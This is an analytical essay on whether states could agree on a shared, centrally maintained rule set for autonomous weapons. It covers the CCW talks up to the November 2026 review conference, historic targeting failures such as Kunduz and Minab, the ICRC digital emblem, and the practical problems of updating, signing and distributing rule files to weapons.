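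States could extend this to the other disputes. An autonomous weapon could carry out only the attacks that every state considers lawful, and a person would have to decide on the rest. The United States could keep its view that the bomb-planting farmer is a target on Tuesday, and its pilots could act on that view, but its drones could attack him only if a person decided to. No government would have to admit that its reading of the law was wrong, because it could accept the limit as policy rather than law, as the United States does when it applies its manual in civil wars.

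Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a weapon that would fire on its own but request higher authorisation if the expected civilian harm exceeded a certain level. They oppose a ban and think existing law can be adapted to autonomous weapons, so they present this weapon as one step in a gradual increase in automation. States could also require higher authorisation for attacks whose legality they dispute.

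Autonomous weapons could still attack tanks, warships and radars well away from civilians, which is close to the limit on targets that the ICRC recommends. They probably couldn't attack the four trucks beside the hospital, since states disagree about how to weigh the harm. They also couldn't attack a tank with one hostage tied to it if any state gave that hostage enough weight to rule out the attack. An enemy that learned this could protect every tank from autonomous weapons by seizing one civilian for each. To prevent that, states would still have to agree on how much weight to give human shields, at least for tanks.

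The core would also restrict some armies more than others. A drone that has lost its link to its operators can't refer a disputed target to them, so it must not attack it. The United States would give up more targets among oil trucks and part-time fighters than states with narrower readings of which ones may be attacked, and it could expect its enemies to jam the link to protect those targets.

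## What have governments negotiated on autonomous weapons so far?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Nearly all of the debate has been about what people may do with these weapons, such as where a commander may send one, for how long and against which targets. Diplomats haven't tried to write rules for the weapons' software to apply.

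Brazil probably came closest to the idea of a shared database. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a Brazilian working paper on using an engineering standard for "ethically driven" robots. The standard, from the engineers' association IEEE, is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms and how they relate. A common vocabulary might help two armies use the same definition of "hospital" in their drones, but it wouldn't determine whether either drone should fire.

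### Limiting the commander or programming the drone

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack army trucks on a road that ambulances use about twice a day, at unpredictable times. If the drone is active for ten minutes, the chance that an ambulance passes is about 1.4%. If it is active for a week, the commander should expect about 14 ambulances. A treaty could therefore protect ambulances fairly well just by limiting how long a drone may operate and over how large an area. An army could comply without changing any software, for instance by giving the drone only enough fuel for ten minutes.

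A coded proportionality test would have to weigh harm against advantage during the flight, each time a truck appeared, using a limit and scales that states had agreed on beforehand. Under a time limit, the commander weighs harm against advantage before launch, and there are only ten minutes in which the situation can change.

Software can also enforce a limit on use, with a timer and a map boundary. Both would be stored constraints of the kind Arkin's governor checks, but they are among the easiest to write, and a treaty could let each army choose how to enforce the limit.

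In 2019 iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, called limits on where and when a weapon can operate "boxed autonomy". It pointed out that these limits may help a commander contain a weapon's mistakes but don't make the weapon more predictable. A drone that confuses ambulances with trucks will still confuse them if it is limited to ten minutes, though it will encounter fewer ambulances.

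By 2023, the conclusions of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) already included limits on targets, duration and the scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

### Ban some weapons, restrict the rest

The ICRC and many states want a "two-tier" treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others.

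In the ICRC's proposal, a weapon is unpredictable if its users can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain what it does. One example is a weapon that keeps learning after activation. Other weapons would face limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of an operation. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off, and armies could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

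The ICRC's proposals would keep autonomous weapons out of situations where the rules that are hardest to code apply. Under the last restriction, an army could not send a drone to hunt trucks beside a hospital, so programmers would not need to write code that judges whether damage to a ward was excessive. The ban on targeting people would similarly remove most of the need for code that recognises surrender or decides whether a farmer is taking part in the fighting.

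It would also restrict armies considerably. Supervision is difficult where the enemy jams the link to an operator, and many battles happen in towns. An army that thinks its software is better than its soldiers will question why it shouldn't use that software.

An autonomous weapon can endanger civilians even when its target is plainly military. In an AFP interview carried in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* in November 2026, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, gave the example of a loitering munition, which circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives onto it. The radar, he said, might stand on infrastructure that civilians also use. A rule that allowed attacks only on radars would still permit that strike.

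### Meaningful human control

Campaign groups start from a broader principle. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) sets out a treaty that would require states to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force", in policing as well as in war. The treaty would ban developing, producing or using weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without such control. It would also ban weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to target people, because Human Rights Watch thinks killing on that basis violates human dignity. For every other weapon that selects its own targets, states would have to take positive steps to keep people in control.

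Human Rights Watch divides control into decision-making, technological and operational components. The technological components, such as a way for an operator to intervene after activation, would have to be built into the weapon. They support the person who makes the legal judgement and don't replace that person with a stored rule.

Nearly every government accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" early on, without agreeing on what it meant. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports definitions that ranged from a commander giving a kill order before launch to a person approving each kill as it happens. In the article's example, a walking robot loaded with explosives is sent to the coordinates of a military outpost, which becomes a makeshift hospital while the robot is on its way. The commander had control under the loose definition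 by choosing the coordinates, but the strict definition requires someone to look at the place again before the robot may explode.

If states adopted the strict definition for all attacks, a shared rule set for autonomous weapons would have almost nothing to govern, because a person would have to approve each one. The loose definition would give the rule set something to govern, but it also permits almost everything armies already do.

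The United States has directly criticized the concept. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it told a 2025 GGE session that "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the variant then under discussion, was a new term and not a requirement of international humanitarian law (IHL). American diplomats added that states interpret such terms differently. They wanted the group to spell out IHL's existing requirements in detail instead, along with specific measures to implement them.

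### The elements of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years and many informal consultations in between. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to diplomats preparing the CCW's review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* has an automatic transcript of his presentation. The elements describe lethal autonomous weapons, confirm that IHL applies to them, and require human judgement and control. They also cover ways to reduce risk over a weapon's life and responsibility for its use.

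Whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it can do. Just before the group adopted the elements, In den Bosch said for the record that the purpose a weapon was designed for and its primary function don't matter, according to a United Nations transcript. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". If officers identify a particular formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen the targets, so the description doesn't cover the weapon. It does cover a weapon that is given only a class of target and decides which members of that class to attack. A drone sent against four trucks that a scout has just reported could therefore fall outside the rules, while the same drone looking for any army trucks would fall under them.

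None of the elements that In den Bosch described would require states to store legal rules in a weapon. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reported the closest provision, a clause in a January 2026 draft that barred a weapon's mission parameters from changing "significantly" without human intervention. To comply, an engineer would have to build something into the weapon, perhaps a lock on its list of targets. But each commander would still choose the parameters, and two armies could lock in opposite ones. Turkey later stated for the record that a paragraph on human control allowed weapons to act autonomously within parameters a person had authorised beforehand.

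The July draft had been stronger. It required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable in how they worked, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Russia, the United States and some others insisted on late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all four words, along with references to design and development and to ethics. Its scope also narrowed from international law as a whole to IHL. In den Bosch's account is a little more favourable, because the final version still required that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

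These deletions matter more for a shared rule set than for limits on use, because programmers put rules into a weapon during design and development, and the text no longer mentions those stages. Traceability would also have helped investigators find out which rule a weapon had applied.

The rolling text of December 2025, the chair's working draft, restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This limit would have been the easiest to code, but it had already been dropped by July. The ICRC asked for it to be restored, pointing out that a bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the time a weapon strikes it. It also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that can be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that closely follows the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.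 Neither proposal was among the elements that In den Bosch presented.

Turkey attached a long statement before joining the consensus. It said that "must" in the text referred only to obligations a state already had, so Turkey, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, took on no new ones. It would not accept the text as a step towards a binding treaty. It also said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". This last condition comes close to rejecting in advance a shared rule set. States could publish the rules and keep the code that implements them secret, but then nobody outside Turkey could tell whether a Turkish drone's software applied the rules as agreed.

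### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday the 21st. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, which in practice lets any one of them block a decision. Supporters of a treaty might have won a majority vote even before the conference began. In September, 70 of the parties backed negotiations on binding rules, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots that Human Rights Watch cited. By November about 100 countries did, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

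Most of the week's drafting took place behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed how the mandate for future work changed:

| Stage | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, and add rules where appropriate |
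| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States, but Russia seems to have been mainly responsible for the last changes. Its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to agree to "negotiate" anything, and it also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks and that the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report of the newspaper's story.

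The new mandate covers 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that the GGE will work on an instrument about how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how armies should implement it, and will recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. A binding protocol is still possible. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate.

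Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own "forms and methods" of human control. The United States wanted something more like guidelines than a treaty because it said IHL already provides a framework. A senior diplomat told the Reuters reporter Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Israel worked to narrow the definition and welcomed the addition of "with lethal force", according to another UN transcript.

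The divide was less clear than a hundred eager governments facing three reluctant ones. Antena 3's report also puts Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, South Korea and Japan among the makers of AI weapons that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet it lists European and NATO countries as supporting a protocol, or at least being open to one. Both accounts can be partly true, since a government can say it is open to a protocol while hoping for something weaker. China was also in the supportive or open group.

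The widest support came from outside the CCW. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, according to an ICRC statement that Anews quoted. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states have no vote in it. General Assembly resolutions like this one aren't binding, which makes them easier to support. Still, 163 is a large majority of the world's governments, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the negotiations to the Assembly.

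### What applies in the meantime

IHL applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. The most detailed rules beyond IHL are national policies. The best known is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the judgement it reserves to operators must be human.

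One requirement in the Pentagon's directive regulates weapon design more closely than the elements agreed in Geneva, because it orders engineers to build in a limit on use. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before it continues. The commander still chooses the time and area, so the directive sets no common figure that another army could copy. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking anyone.

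Also in 2023, the United States launched a legally non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than fifty countries endorsed. Just Security reports that Washington has since suspended its work on the declaration. In February 2026, about a third of the countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, agreed to another declaration, but the United States and China did not (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

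Suppliers can set limits by contract. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose and responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. A contract can be more precise than a declaration, and a company can withdraw its product. But the limit covers only that company's models, and an army that dislikes it can buy from a competitor.

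The newest statements came from the two largest military powers, the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the week of the Geneva conference, and the American delegation told the others there that the two had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should remain "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

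Neither government has published any text specifying when a person must be involved, or in what. A commander who approves each strike is involved in a military decision, but so is one who launches a drone on Monday and lets it choose targets until Friday. An unwritten promise could cover both cases, and neither side could show that the other had broken it.

### What this means for a common code

A binding code of decision rules for weapons would require much more from these governments than they have so far been willing to give. In November, they disagreed over whether to "negotiate" at all. After three years of work, the elements in the July draft filled 22 paragraphs. The ICRC's list of customary rules has 161 entries, which would take states about 22 years at the same pace. This estimate is rough, because many of the 161 rules have nothing to do with targeting and could be left out, while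 negotiators would probably go more slowly if every rule came with a figure for certainty or acceptable harm.

The central body would meet resistance even if its rules were mild. The United States voted against a 2025 UN resolution on military AI that mostly arranged for talks, on the grounds that it risked leading towards global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. An office that kept the master copy of every army's targeting rules would go much further in that direction. Russia wants to choose its own methods of control, and Turkey won't share code.

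But the American position also leaves room for agreement. The United States has asked for more detail about what existing law requires and how to implement it, which is also the subject of the new mandate. Turkey was willing to accept the September text as "a technical reference". A common legal minimum presented as nothing more, with no new obligations or inspectors, might be compatible with both positions. Governments could begin with test cases. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has written a collection of realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, each with questions about the law. It ran four workshops on them for delegates during the GGE's last session, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. If governments published their answers, engineers could start by coding the cases where the answers matched.

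A voluntary reference of that sort would let careful armies avoid mistakes and might expose some disagreements over the law, but governments could still follow their own interpretations. Austria argued for something firmer in September, warning that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

The states that want binding rules could also write them outside the CCW. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, a group of governments banned them in a separate treaty, which 162 countries eventually joined. States also negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW. A hundred governments could adopt a shared rule set the same way, without Russia's consent.

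The mine ban works partly because a country can give up mines regardless of what software its neighbours use, and because a mine in the ground is visible evidence of a violation. A common code for autonomous weapons is less useful to its members if the main producers stay out. Members might have the most leverage as customers, since many of them buy drones abroad and a buyer can specify what software a weapon must carry. If enough of them put the same rules into their contracts, Turkish or Israeli manufacturers might install those rules to win the sale, whatever position their own governments had taken in Geneva. The rules would then cover exported drones, but the producing countries' own forces could still use different ones.

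## Who would update the rules, and how would changes reach the weapons?

A shared rule set would start to go out of date as soon as states adopted it, some parts much faster than others. The law of war changes over years or decades, rules of engagement (ROE) can change overnight, and facts about a place can change in minutes. For example, doctors might start treating patients in a warehouse that a drone could lawfully have attacked that morning.

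If states shared only a legal minimum, each army would continue to change its own rules of engagement without outside approval. A central body would maintain the shared legal rules, and someone would also have to keep track of the facts.

### How often the law changes

Arkin stored the law of war in the governor's long-term memory because he thought it unlikely to change, and he required two-key permission for any edit. The slow pace of treaty changes supports his view. *How international humanitarian law develops* dates the first Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers to 1864 and its replacements to 1906, 1929 and 1949. The 1949 version is still in force. The ICRC drafted rules on protecting civilians in 1957, and states took another twenty years to adopt Additional Protocol I.

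But a constraint also contains an interpretation of the treaty, and interpretations change more often. The Pentagon revised its position on human shields after eighteen months and its position on doubt in 2023. Courts can also change which wars a rule covers. In the 1995 Tadić case, appeal judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that many rules on how to fight also apply in civil wars. If a file had marked those rules "wars between states only", a programmer would have had to remove the mark, though some governments might have rejected the change.

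The law can also become less strict. Lithuania's withdrawal from the ban on cluster munitions took effect in March 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk* (2025). If a Lithuanian weapon had stored that ban in its long-term memory, someone would have had to delete the ban.

Arkin was right about the wording of the treaties but too optimistic about the code for the rules. Whoever maintains a shared rule set should probably expect to change a definition or a number every few years, usually without any change to a treaty.

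### Who could keep the master copy?

The obvious body to update the rules is a conference of states that decides by consensus, as the CCW does. Any state could then block a change, even a small one acting for a powerful ally. Updates would also be slow. CCW members adopted stricter rules on mines in May 1996, but these didn't take effect until December 1998. Even then, they bound only the states that had ratified them, and the others remained bound by the 1980 version.

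Additional Protocol I contains a faster procedure for amending its first annex, which specifies how medical units identify themselves. One entry describes the flashing blue light that marks medical aircraft at night. Under Article 98, two-thirds of the states voting at a meeting can adopt an amendment to the annex. States then have a year to object, and unless a third of them do, the amendment takes effect three months later for every state that hasn't objected. A revision made this way came into force in March 1994.

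States accepted majority voting there because little depends on the colour of a light. They would be more careful with a certainty threshold, even though it also looks like a technical setting. Much of the argument would be about which entries counted as technical.

A group of experts would avoid the veto. Lawyers invited by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia wrote the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber warfare, published in 2013 with a second edition in 2017. Experts also wrote the 1994 *San Remo Manual* on war at sea. Neither manual is a treaty, so governments can ignore them, and governments will want to know who picked the experts. Most of the first Tallinn group came from NATO countries, and Russia and China would be unlikely to accept rules from a group like that.

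The third candidate is an engineering body such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It works by "rough consensus", so a large minority can stall a standard but a few objectors can't stop one. It spent about four years on the latest version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and finished in 2018. Companies that can afford to send engineers to every meeting have the most influence, and for weapons those would be the manufacturers. Engineers also have no special authority on moral questions such as how many civilian deaths are too many, though they are well qualified to decide how a weapon checks a digital signature.

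| Keeper | Who could block a change | Who could capture it | How long changes take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference using consensus | Any member | A powerful state, directly or through an ally | 31 months to take effect for the 1996 mine rules |
| Conference using the annex procedure | A third of the members | A bloc with two-thirds of the votes | At least 15 months |
| Expert group | Nobody, though states can ignore the result | Whoever picks and pays the experts | 4 years between Tallinn editions; nearly 10 years for the ICRC's study of customary law |
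| Standards body | A large minority of participants | Companies that send many engineers | About 4 years for TLS |

States could divide the work, with a conference setting the numbers, lawyers maintaining the test cases and engineers the file format. But none of these bodies works fast enough to correct an error that is killing people. If a rule ignored everyone inside unlisted buildings, even 15 months would be too long to wait for a fix. The keeper would need an emergency power to tighten a rule at once and hold the vote afterwards. Armies would fear that power too, since whoever controlled it could stop their weapons from firing during a war.

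### Lists of places not to attack

The American no-strike list is probably the best-known working example of the second job, keeping track of facts. But an accurate entry is useless if it doesn't reach the weapon. The hospital at Kunduz was on the list when an American gunship struck it in 2015, but the crew had taken off early without the list. One of the aircraft's critical communications systems then failed on the way, so the crew couldn't receive updates, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). Commanders had also diverted the crew in the air from a different mission, so loading only the places near the planned target would not have helped. Afterwards, the military began loading the list before take-off and verified the coordinates of similar facilities across Afghanistan, CENTCOM announced.

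The opposite error, a building wrongly listed as military, killed more people. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. According to the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By about 2017, walls separated it from the compound. Satellite images from the next year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings.

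An American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019. But the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, and at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. The official entry still described a military facility when the missiles struck.

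Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that people normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. In the assault on Iran, the US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the order for such a large assault had shortened the time for checks. The military had also cut its civilian-protection staff. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, also based on Bloomberg's report, adds that some officers expected Maven, Palantir's AI system, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

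A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe the strike was a war crime. It also found that the US had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*), so the failure to update the data was worse than negligence. The Pentagon hasn't published its own findings.

An autonomous weapon with a perfect proportionality rule would have made the same mistake if it had used the same entry, because its estimate of civilian harm would have included no children. Each entry therefore needs to record the name of the person who last checked it and the date of that check. A weapon should treat an old "military" entry as doubtful, but it should keep following an old "hospital" entry until somebody confirms that the patients have left.

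### Telling the other side

A no-strike list belongs to one army. Humanitarian notification systems are closer to a shared database because they pass the locations of hospitals and aid workers to several armies, but their record is poor.

In Syria, hospitals and aid groups could give their coordinates to the United Nations, which passed them to Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition. After repeated strikes on those locations, the UN Secretary-General appointed a board of inquiry. Its summary, published in April 2020, found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out attacks on health facilities, a school and a refuge for children, but didn't name Russia. Two months later, Russia left the notification arrangement.

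Israeli drones attacked a World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza on 1 April 2024, killing seven aid workers, even though the charity had cleared the convoy's movements with the Israeli military. The military's inquiry found that officers had mistaken the cars for vehicles carrying Hamas gunmen and had broken army procedures. The army dismissed two officers. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the military said the drone's camera couldn't make it out at night. Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal who reviewed the case for the Australian government, also concluded that the Israelis hadn't knowingly attacked the charity.

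A constraint in the weapon might have prevented the attack in Gaza if somebody had entered the convoy's route and the weapon could track a moving protected object. It would not have stopped a government that wanted to bomb hospitals, because that government would have left the list out of its weapons.

### The digital emblem

Since 2020, the ICRC has been working on a digital emblem that would identify protected sites to machines. It would mark computers as a red cross marks an ambulance. A hospital's server would carry a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An attacker who found the signature would know that the law protects the server. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* says the organization settled on one design, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), after nearly four years of consultations.

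The emblem isn't in use yet. The ICRC showed a prototype in Geneva in July 2026, and several national Red Cross societies have tested it, but further testing will take several years, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. The IETF and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, still have to develop standards for it. States also have to add the emblem to international law, either by amending the annex that contains the blue light or by negotiating a fourth additional protocol, which would take longer.

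The digital emblem is doing better politically than the talks on autonomous weapons. Governments and Red Cross societies encouraged the work in a consensus resolution, and the IETF has set up a working group, according to Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust*. ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) reports that a Chinese internet conference selected the project in November as an outstanding case. The emblem requires very little of an army, because it adds no new rule and can't stop an attack. Former ICRC delegate Philippe Stoll says in Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* that its purpose is to ensure that attackers can't claim they didn't know.

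The ICRC's project covers servers and data, but a hospital could in principle broadcast a similar signature to drones by radio. The signed message would have to include the hospital's coordinates, or an enemy could record the broadcast and replay it from a tank. The coordinates would let a drone detect that the tank was in the wrong place. Drones would also have to keep treating a hospital as a hospital if its broadcast stopped, because jamming or a power cut could interrupt it.

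### Following one correction to the weapon

Suppose states agree to correct the rules after the case in which a drone filmed people carrying stretchers into an unlisted warehouse, then killed 30 patients there. The new rule requires a weapon to treat a building as a possible hospital for 24 hours after detecting a stretcher being carried in. The text of that rule would then have to pass through six more stages.

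1. Programmers translate it into a condition, such as StretcherSeenEntering AND LessThan24Hours. Lawyers check the code as well as the text, since a slip like the reversed proportionality formula is invisible in the legal wording.
2. Each state accepts the new version. Some need only a minister's signature, and others may want a vote in parliament. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I gives them a reason for a fresh legal review, because the weapon will now choose its targets differently.
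3. Engineers test the code on every type of weapon. With 40 types, 200 test scenes and three kinds of weather, that comes to 24,000 tests.
4. The keeper signs the file so that weapons can reject forgeries. Each version also needs a number, and weapons must refuse to go back to a lower one. An enemy could otherwise feed them an old file that still has a valid signature.
5. Armies send the file to depots, ships and bases, sometimes by courier, because a missile in a sealed container may have no connection to anything.
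6. Crews load it and record which weapon has which version.

The third stage can fail in a way that is easy to miss. A missile that finds its target by radar alone can't detect stretchers, so StretcherSeenEntering is never true. In Arkin's governor, a prohibition blocks an attack only when its condition is true, so the missile would load the correction, pass its signature check and be as dangerous as before. The software needs an "unknown" value in addition to true and false, and states would have to decide what a weapon does when a condition is unknown. If "unknown" blocked the attack, the missile could never be used against a building.

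Changes to the law can wait for a courier, but changes to the facts can't. Suppose a city has 500 protected sites, and each week 2% of the entries become wrong because a clinic has moved or a shelter has opened somewhere else. After ten weeks,

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

of the original entries are wrong, or about 90 sites. A drone that had spent those ten weeks in a container would be dangerous in that city even if its legal rules were perfectly up to date.

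One answer is to make the list of sites expire, perhaps 48 hours after the last update. A drone with an expired list could still attack warships or radars far from any town, but not targets inside the city. An enemy could then protect every truck there by jamming the updates for two days. Without an expiry date, the drone would keep attacking with information that became more outdated each day. I expect most generals would choose no expiry date, but the Minab strike is a good argument for requiring one.

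### Two versions in the same war

Different versions are fairly harmless when they differ only in how cautious they are. If version 8 tightens a rule in version 7, drones with version 8 behave as if they were under a national caveat. Allies sharing a mission could let a drone attack only what both versions allow. But then a rule that version 8 relaxed would stay strict until the last ally had updated.

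People can be killed if weapons recognise different signals. Suppose version 8 of the database lets soldiers surrender to a drone by flashing a torch three times. A drone running version 7 would not recognise the signal, and the flashes would reveal the soldier's position. States would therefore have to load a new signal into every weapon before telling anyone to use it, and tell people to stop using an old signal before removing it from any weapon. Nobody could safely use a new signal until the slowest army had updated all its weapons, including the oldest missiles in its depots.

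Enemies also have a reason to update late. If a new version adds a restriction, the army that installs it first gives up targets that the other side can still attack. States could avoid this by loading the new version early and having every weapon switch to it at midnight on an agreed date. If a weapon took the time from satellite signals, a fake signal could make it switch at the wrong time, so it would need its own clock.

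However the rules are updated, the log of each attack should record which version the weapon used. An investigator can then run the same data through that version and check whether the weapon followed it.

### One mistake, one target for hackers, one map

Central updates can spread a mistake quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Software companies reduce this risk by sending an update to a small share of machines first. That approach works badly for weapons if every army has to switch to the new rules at the same time, and few armies would volunteer to receive an update before the others.

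The central copy would also be a target for intelligence services. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, an American maker of network software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The company had signed them as usual, but a signature proves only where a file came from, not that it is safe.

States could split the signing key so that, say, five of seven governments had to approve each release. Each army could also compare the released file with the text its diplomats had agreed to. Weapons could accept stricter rules quickly and looser ones only after national approval, but hackers could still exploit the stricter rules. If they added a false hospital at every tank depot, one side's drones would stop attacking tanks.

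A shared list of protected places is the riskiest file, because some armies attack hospitals on purpose. Encryption would offer only limited protection, even if it let a weapon check whether a given spot is protected without revealing the other entries. A city 10 kilometres across contains just a million squares of 10 metres by 10, so anyone with a working copy of the list, such as an enemy who captured one drone, could test them all in seconds and map the hospitals.

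The digital emblem has raised similar worries. *Red Cross eyes digital emblem for cyberspace protection* mentions fears that it would point attackers to "soft targets" and that others would use it as false cover. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC replies that people could have feared the same for ambulances when the red cross appeared in 1864, but that marked ambulances turned out to be safer. That argument is harder to make for Syria. A large hospital probably loses little by being listed, since an enemy air force can find it anyway, but a clinic in a basement may be safer if nobody knows where it is.

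But a shared database also lets one correction reach every weapon. An army that finds a flaw in its targeting rules now has no duty to tell anyone else, and may prefer not to. With a common file, the army that hit the warehouse would report the flaw once and every member's drones would stop making that mistake. I think this benefit outweighs the risks for legal rules, which change slowly and which most armies could publish, provided each army tests a release before loading it. It probably doesn't for a worldwide map of hospitals, where it would be better to let each hospital choose whom to tell about its location.

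### Leaving

States can also change the rules that bind them by withdrawing from a treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the ban on anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. The ban had 166 members in late 2025 and had looked like one of the firmest weapons treaties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) records that the five states gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025. Each exit took effect six months after notice.

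Countries in an armed conflict can't withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other members declared that the treaty doesn't permit this. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has continued to make and use mines, including types that drones drop. The ban on leaving in wartime therefore kept Ukraine formally in the treaty but didn't stop its army from using mines.

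All five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty border Russia, which never joined. This is a problem for a shared rule set, because Russia is among the states least likely to adopt one, and its neighbours would be the members with the strongest reason to drop it. Withdrawal isn't inevitable, though, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in. Lebanon joined in May 2026, during a war, after years of saying that its security situation prevented it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). The treaty now has 162 members.

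Leaving the mine ban involves a delay that changing software does not. The ban's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, so a country that leaves has to build new ones, which gives its neighbours time to notice and object. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland will start producing a million in 2028, about two years after its exit took effect, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

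To abandon the shared rules, an army would only have to load a different file. It could write and test that file years in advance while remaining a member in good standing, then install it when a war began. A six-month notice period would not help unless outsiders could tell which file a weapon was running.

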